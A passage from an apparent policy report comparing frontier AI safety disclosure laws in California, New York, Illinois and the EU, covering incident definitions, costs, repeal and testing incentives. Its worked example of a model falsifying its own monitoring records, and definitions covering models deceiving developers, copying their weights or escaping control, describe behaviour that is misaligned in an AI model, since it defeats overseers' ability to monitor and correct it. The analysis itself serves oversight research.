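| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
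| What they publish | Frontier framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Under the Code of Practice, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes to the regulator | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and the redacted audit report | Incident reports; under the Code, the full framework and model report; answers to requests for information |
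| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
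| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

### Which companies and risks the state laws cover

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later training the company adds to an earlier model, so a company can also become a frontier developer by further training a model that was once below the threshold.

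Frontier developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model. But the penalty clauses of all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a small company with a very powerful model could fail to report an incident without risking these penalties.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

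Several exclusions narrow this further. A company doesn't have to count the risk from information available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### One model release under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue starts training its first frontier model in January. Its engineers start using the model in May, and customers can buy access from September.

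Once the training run makes the company a large frontier developer, it must publish a frontier framework on its website. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using them internally. The company might write that any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs extra safeguards before release. It could also set a much higher threshold, because SB 53 requires it to describe its approach but doesn't prescribe one.

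If tests in August show that the model has crossed the pathogen threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised or change the framework. It has 30 days to publish a change, so the public might not learn about a weaker rule until after the model is on sale.

Between May and September, the company doesn't have to publish a report on the model. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models that a company makes available to others, and access given mainly for development or testing doesn't count. But the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the Office about. Only officials who need the information may see it.

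In September the company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must state the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions, and must give people a way to contact the developer. Because this company is large, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The company may put all this in a system card, the document about a model's abilities and safety tests that many developers already publish.

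No state official has to approve the report, and the company can release the model as soon as the report is published. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In November, engineers discover that the model, during ordinary work, has been falsifying the records the company uses to monitor it. The company concludes that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It now has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must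 also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

If the company fails to report, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, a little over four hours' revenue for a company of this size. The same maximum applies to other violations, such as making a materially false statement about following the framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

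### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
2. Actual harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. "Loss of control" of a model, if somebody dies or is injured as a result.
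4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category doesn't require harm to have happened, so it is the main source of early warnings. It also leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The company in the example would have nothing to report if the model had falsified its records during a test designed to provoke deception, or if the company reasonably concluded that the deception didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

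The other categories exclude some events that officials might want to know about. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a model's weights, the first category would apply only if somebody was hurt. A model that broke into a company's computers and caused $50 million of damage would also probably fall outside the definition if nobody was injured and the model hadn't deceived its developer. The second category wouldn't cover the break-in because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

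California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition that also covers theft of model weights leading to property damage. Employees whose job is to assess or manage these dangers can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't, although it leaves duties under other laws in place.

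### What changes in New York

If the imaginary company also offers its model in New York, most of its paperwork will be the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. One small difference is that New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of its approach.

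The deadlines for incident reports differ more. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, gives a company 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened or has learned enough to reasonably believe so. California's SB 53 gives it 15 days from when it discovers the incident, but doesn't define discovery. If engineers learn enough on 1 November to reasonably believe an incident has happened and confirm it on 10 November, the New York deadline is 4 November, while the company could argue that its California deadline is 25 November. From 2027, a company that operates nationwide will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline.

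The reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, this office has general power to make rules to implement the law. It may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as information about what happened after an incident, if it decides they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore close some of the gaps in its reporting system without a new statute. The office can't use this power to dictate the substance of a company's safety rules, because the additional requirements the law mentions all concern information.

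Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid share. The filing is much like a business registration, since the company doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

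### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York, but companies must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which is a larger change. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits of frontier developers.

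The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read this material on site and take no copies.

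The auditor must write a report that states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A company that skips the audit can face the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident.

The audit is a real check on the company's claims, and California's SB 53 lacks one because legislators dropped audits from the bill. But the auditor only has to check compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can pass by adopting a weak framework and following it. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for incidents the company failed to report.

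### How the EU regime differs

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly those whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the EU threshold.

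Providers have four duties under Article 55. They must test their models, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so reporting those risks is not enough to comply. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. They must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

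The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a model report with its risk assessment and safeguards. The signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It writes the criteria for that judgement, much as a developer in California writes its own framework, but must justify them to a regulator with power to intervene.

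The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

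A single death or badly damaged building can meet the EU definition of a reportable incident, whereas the American laws cover harm only if it is physical injury from particular causes or catastrophic in scale. But the EU definition requires that harm occur. If a model falsified its monitoring records, the developer would have to report it under the American laws, but the incident might not meet the EU definition until the deception led to harm.

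The Code partly fills this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another system. Companies have five days to report these breaches, two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company must file the initial report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code would require reports of both the stolen weights and the $50 million break-in, which companies would probably not have to report under the American laws.

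### Rules inside the disclosure laws

None of the four regimes is purely a disclosure law. New York and Illinois, like California, hold large developers to their own frameworks.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It also lists holding developers to their safety commitments as a benefit. Enforcing those commitments makes the first stage stronger than disclosure alone, but it may also lead companies to disclose vaguer commitments, since they can be penalized for missing precise ones.

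The amended RAISE Act drops the 2025 version's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so New York's substantive requirements are now close to California's. Illinois adds an outside check on whether companies comply. The EU already has much of what Americans would call a second stage of stricter rules, since developers must reduce systemic risk regardless of what they promise in their own documents. The argument for starting with disclosure to find out whether binding duties are necessary therefore fits American policy much better than European policy.

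### Enforcement and federal law in December 2026

The Commission gained its main powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) explained in *EU AI Supervision Enters the Substantive Enforcement Stage*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Commission can demand documents, examine a model directly, order a company to correct problems and impose fines. In the most serious cases, it can have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release. The imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

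The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to rely only on developers' own reports.

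The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It has not postponed the duties of frontier developers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but the most capable models are newer.

Congress could override all three state laws but has not done so. According to CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, while legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed bills similar to California's. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators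 were working on a different draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The states have prepared for a federal reporting system that leaves their own laws in place. California and New York may let companies meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state one if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require companies to send the state a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

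## How cheap are these duties, and can they be undone?

In the worked example, a disclosure duty cost 1 and a strict rule cost 40, but both numbers were invented. Some of the real costs have been officially estimated: California has estimated its staffing costs, and a federal agency once estimated how many hours companies would spend on reports. Other costs, such as the damage if somebody steals a confidential filing, are much harder to estimate and could be larger.

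### What governments spend

California's governor proposed ten new posts to carry out SB 53, at a total of about $2.8 million in the first year and $2.7 million a year afterwards, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and confidential risk summaries, would get two posts and $618,000 a year. The same budget would give the Office slightly more, three posts and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight posts and $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year.

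Some earlier estimates were too high and others too low. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, suggested that the Office might need the low millions of dollars a year, the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands, and the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, perhaps a few hundred thousand. A few weeks before, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) had come closer on the Department of Justice, at $2 million a year for eight staff. The attorney general was then still supposed to collect the incident reports and audit summaries. Legislators later gave the reports to the Office and dropped the audits, yet the Department of Justice's request hardly changed.

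These sums are tiny for a state whose emergency office alone has a $3 billion budget. But two people would have to run the reporting system, protect the files and read everything frontier developers send. If California wants the reports analysed in depth, it will probably have to spend more.

New York will make large developers pay for its new office instead, though the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* doesn't specify the amount. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the New York bill included this charge. If the office cost $2.7 million a year, as in California, and five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $540,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

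### Half a job instead of an email

California's fiscal analyses cover only the state's own costs. There is an official estimate of the work for companies, but it is for a federal rule that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed the rule in September 2024. It would have required regular reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations or owned very large computing clusters. Winter and Bullock describe the total burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months.

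According to the Bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company would first email the Bureau every quarter about training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. A company with nothing new to report could stop there. Otherwise, the Bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover how it protected its training runs and model weights, who owned the weights, and how its models performed in red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to find dangerous flaws. If the Bureau wanted clarification, the company would have another seven days to reply.

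The Bureau expected all companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on this, and thought between zero and 15 companies crossed its thresholds. If there were five, each would spend 1,000 hours, or about half an employee's working year. At an assumed $250 an hour for lawyers and engineers, that is $250,000 per company, or 0.05 percent of $500 million in revenue. If the Bureau's estimate is roughly correct, Winter and Bullock understate the work but are right that it is small. The Bureau had some relevant experience, since it had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024.

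The state laws also require companies to publish documents. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what leading developers already did, which suggests that the extra cost is low. But in the same letter, quoted by the California Legislature, Anthropic warned that without the law companies might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that is right, the law's cost includes whatever companies would have saved by cutting back. The law would cost least if companies would have kept their programmes anyway, and more as competition gave them more reason to cut back.

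Legal review is another cost. A company that can be fined for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk will probably want lawyers to check each framework and system card. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for more flexibility when a company can't establish all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses the concern about the 15-day deadline by letting companies amend their incident reports later. The groups don't estimate compliance costs in the long extract from their letter that legislative staff reproduced.

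The Bureau's figure is a poor guide to Illinois and the EU, whose rules probably cost companies considerably more than California's. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are "not quite as light-touch" as reports, though they still expect the burden to be fairly small. The EU's Code of Practice involves much more reporting than California's law.

### Trade secrets and stolen reports

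Publication can help competitors, so the state laws let companies redact trade secrets. The trade groups argued that confidential material should be exempt from disclosure, so that companies wouldn't have to justify each redaction. An exemption would reduce the risk of accidentally revealing a secret, but readers would no longer know that something was missing.

Confidential reports could also be stolen. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests, but that doesn't stop a hacker or a foreign intelligence agency. The Bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Its files would have described how each leading company guarded its model weights, which would help someone steal them. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies that would have been covered didn't object to reporting in principle,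 but OpenAI and Anthropic stressed that the government had to handle the information securely. They also suggested changes to what companies reported and how often.

Even a small chance that reports are stolen could cost more than the paperwork. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance each year that stolen reports would lead to a $1 billion loss. The expected loss would be $10 million a year, more than three times what California proposes to spend on the law. The probability and the loss here are invented, and the true probability might be far lower, but staff budgets alone don't show whether a reporting duty is cheap.

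California limits this danger by asking only for short incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. A thief would therefore gain less from California's files than from the Bureau's, but officials also learn less from them.

Each additional recipient also gives a report another place it can leak from. From 2027, a company might have to report the same incident to California's emergency office, New York's new office, two Illinois agencies and the EU's AI Office. New York's office may pass reports on to other government bodies. The risk of leaks is another argument for the single federal system that Winter and Bullock prefer.

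### Will the costs grow?

ICLE, the research organisation that argues for "strategic forbearance", warns that costs multiply as more states pass their own AI laws. It cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that conflicting state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Unlike privacy laws, which affect a huge number of companies and define important terms differently from state to state, the frontier AI laws affect a handful of companies and largely copy one another.

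Complying with these laws in a second state should cost a company much less than complying in the first. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which compares the two states' laws, the law firm Cooley considers a single compliance programme for California and New York feasible. But it warns that New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to introduce further differences.

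Smaller companies are a more serious concern. ICLE points out that they can't easily absorb fixed costs such as legal review. If compliance cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 10 percent for one earning $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

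The Bureau's rule had no revenue threshold. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the rule's reliance on computing thresholds. The Bureau expected the number of covered companies to rise as AI advanced, although it could have slowed the increase by updating the thresholds.

The California trade groups had nearly the opposite complaint about SB 53. They objected that the law focused on large companies even though a small one might build an equally dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They have a point, but addressing it would mean imposing the heavier duties on the companies that can least afford them. SB 53 is cheap partly because it requires little of some small developers whose models might turn out to be dangerous.

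### Three meanings of "reversible"

Disclosure duties are fully reversible only in the sense that a legislature can repeal the law. People who call them reversible might instead mean that those who paid for the law can recover their money, or that somebody can withdraw the information, but neither is fully possible.

Repeal stops future spending but doesn't return the hours employees have already spent on reports. Agencies can move their staff to other work, though a secure reporting system may have little other use. If the costs are as low as the official figures, these losses are minor.

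Withdrawing information is harder. A company that deletes a framework from its website can't delete other people's copies or make a competitor forget what it read. If an agency destroys its confidential files, a thief who has already copied them still has the copies. This permanence also helps legislators, who keep what they learned from a disclosure law even if they repeal it.

Repeal can be quick. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also reports pressure from the technology industry. The state had repealed and replaced the original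 text by the end of March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect.

Besides dropping the ban on unreasonably risky models, legislators removed yearly audits and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but they also added transparency reports, regular summaries of internal risks, the disclosure statement and the fee. California legislators had made the same cut to the maximum penalty when they dropped audits from SB 53. Illinois then brought audits back. So far, disclosure duties have survived political bargaining better than audits and substantive rules, and they spread from one state to three in less than ten months.

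That is some evidence that disclosure laws last, which fits Winter and Bullock's general warning that regulation is "sticky". But these laws are too new to show how often legislatures repeal such duties after companies have been subject to them for years. Reporting systems in older industries have longer histories.

### Repeal before anyone has learned much

The Bureau's rule shows how easily a disclosure duty can disappear. It rested on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. Some conservatives objected to this use of the Act. President Trump revoked the order after returning to office in 2025, and the Bureau eventually abandoned the proposal. Neither step required a vote in Congress, and companies hadn't yet begun to comply.

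This is how a reversible policy is supposed to work, but the government also lost most of what it might have learned. The January 2024 survey gave it one set of answers, and the rule would have added another every quarter. If the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, the Bureau would have had eight rounds of notifications by December 2026. The reporting system ended because it lost its legal basis, and nothing in Winter and Bullock's account suggests that officials had studied the first answers and found them useless.

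The state laws have firmer foundations, but they take time to produce evidence. California's emergency office doesn't have to send legislators its first summary of incidents until January 2027, and New York's office has until January 2028. If Congress overrode the laws before then, companies and agencies would already have paid to set up the system, but legislators would have learned little from it. In the worked example, a duty was worthwhile if the government had about a 15 percent chance of acting on an alarm. A 50 percent chance of repeal before any alarm could arrive would double that threshold to about 30 percent. Companies that expect their reports to look bad also have the most reason to lobby for early repeal.

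ICLE wants future AI rules to include regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a law unless legislators renew it. This would protect companies from paying indefinitely for useless reports, but a disclosure law that expired after one year might produce only a single summary, while a five-year term would let officials compare several. Legislators can also weaken a duty without repealing it, by refusing to fund the staff who read the reports. California's two posts depend on the state's general budget, so they are more exposed to such cuts than New York's office, which developers will fund.

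## Do disclosure duties make companies produce useful evidence?

Even a well-funded agency can read only what companies send it, and companies decide how hard to look for dangers. A company that must disclose whatever it finds may choose to look less, so a disclosure duty could leave everyone, including the company, knowing less than before.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this problem for consumer products. Firms in the model don't know how much harm their product will do, but they can pay for a test to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Silence makes customers suspicious, but they can't tell whether the firm is hiding a bad result or never ran a test, so a firm with a bad result loses less by staying silent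 than by disclosing it. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must also reveal bad results, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms will pay for a test.

In one example, 90 percent of customers value a product at 5 and the other 10 percent value it at 7. The product has a 25 percent chance of doing each customer 4 units of harm and a 75 percent chance of doing 6, for an average of 5.5. Production is free. The test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

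Suppose firms must disclose what they learn. A firm that doesn't test can sell only to the keener customers, who will pay 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, so it earns 0.15 per potential customer. If it tests and finds low harm, it can sell to everybody at 5 − 4 = 1 and earn 1. If it finds high harm, only the keener customers will buy, at 7 − 6 = 1, and it earns 0.1. A firm that tests therefore earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325 on average, before the cost of the test. The gain over not testing is 0.175, less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests.

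If firms may stay silent, customers estimate the average harm from a silent firm's product at 5.71, and the keener customers will still pay 1.29 for it. A firm can withhold a bad result and suffer no extra damage, so the test becomes worth buying for firms that can get it for 0.2.

| | Firms must disclose | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit with a test, before paying for it | 0.325 | 0.346 |
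| Profit without a test | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test | None | Half |
| Benefit to society per potential customer | 0.150 | 0.163 |

Society does slightly better under voluntary disclosure in this case, because customers at least find out about some of the safer products. But if the probability of low harm is 80 percent, firms with cheap tests run them under either rule, and mandatory disclosure is better, at 0.79 against 0.70, because customers also learn about bad test results. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

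The result also depends on who pays for the harm. If firms had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms had been, customers would have no reason to care about the test, and the two rules would have the same effect. Such liability would help little with catastrophic AI risks, because a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims.

The worked example of a disclosure duty assumed that companies would test as much as before. If they instead responded to the duty by halving their testing, and true and false alarms both halved as a result, the government's net gain from the duty would fall from 5.8 to 2.4. The duty would stop being worthwhile only if companies cut their testing by about 85 percent. But this calculation overstates the duty's value, because it leaves out the dangers that engineers would have found and fixed themselves through the testing that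 was cut.

### What SB 53 leaves to the company

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives companies room to investigate risks less. Its official digest refers to summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company therefore has less to summarise if it investigates less, and nothing to summarise if it makes no assessment.

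Developers must follow their own frameworks, which limits this freedom somewhat, since a developer that promises quarterly tests can't quietly drop them. But the developer chooses what to promise. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the framework, and that developers have wide discretion over what their reports contain.

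Outsiders most need information about models that companies are using only internally. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, available internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Outsiders can't test a model during such a period unless the company lets them.

AI companies may have less incentive to investigate than the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Those firms test because good results attract customers, but customers don't see results that are filed confidentially. A bad result could also oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release.

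However, companies have reason to test even without a legal duty, because a model that deletes code or sabotages research costs its developer money. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months by February 2026, so it started before SB 53 took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, but it also had good commercial reasons to monitor models that were writing its software.

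*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, partly because they must publish a framework describing how they handle internal risks. That may well be true, but a company can honestly report the results of a shallow test. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the internal models and the systems around them.

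### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies had published these frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. The scores provide a useful baseline from just before SB 53 took effect.

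The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an unreasonable standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

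Many promises were also hard to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would take other important steps "as appropriate". They often didn't say who would decide. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

The study measured only what companies promised. A company could have had good safety practices that it didn't write down, or made strong promises that it ignored. The scores also involved judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 of them.

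The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the first five months of SB 53. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

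Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the institute thought these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

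This fits the worry that companies will promise less once they can be penalized for breaking a promise. But competition would have pushed them in the same direction without any law, and the Index can't separate the two causes. Comparing the Index's grades with SaferAI's percentages can't measure the effect of SB 53 either, because the two studies cover different companies and use different scales. They also aren't fully independent, since the institute drew on SaferAI's criteria and evidence.

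The institute behind the Index campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That has little to do with how openly the company describes its models. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety. This makes Mistral's failing grade hard to interpret, because under European rules, the full documents go to the AI Office, and the graders relied mainly on what was public.

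### What became public, and what can't be compared

The public can read more about the risks of frontier AI now than in early 2025. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use. Meta's gives more detail on how the company identifies threats. Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on the risks from its models, including the risk that they might sabotage its work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the first assessment of internal risks across several companies after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

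OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how much these documents can reveal. OpenAI wrote that outside testers had spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (techniques that reliably get a model to help with forbidden requests) and had found six complete ones. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed another in about ten hours of manual testing. And it admitted that it monitored internal use after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm the way a full set of safeguards would.

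It's hard to credit the law with most of this evidence. OpenAI had been publishing system cards for years before SB 53 required transparency reports, and no state law required the four companies to give METR access. SB 53 may do more to stop companies from cutting back on disclosure than to produce new evidence, which is roughly what Anthropic hoped for when it supported the bill. The law's most distinctive new source is the confidential summaries, which the public can't see.

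Companies' disclosures are also hard to compare. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity capability "High" if the model removes obstacles to large hacking operations, and it bases this rating on three tests, one of which it developed itself. Another company can define its danger level differently and choose other tests. If one company's model reaches its own threshold and another's doesn't, a regulator can't conclude that the first model is more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues propose a common reporting template partly to make disclosures comparable.

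Companies can also leave out whole subjects. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI's evaluations contained no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The public record doesn't show whether xAI never ran such tests or ran them without reporting it. Customers in Polinsky and Shavell's model face the same uncertainty when a firm is silent.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

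The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public dispute over compliance with California's SB 53. OpenAI had not previously treated a model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out danger levels and the safeguards each requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

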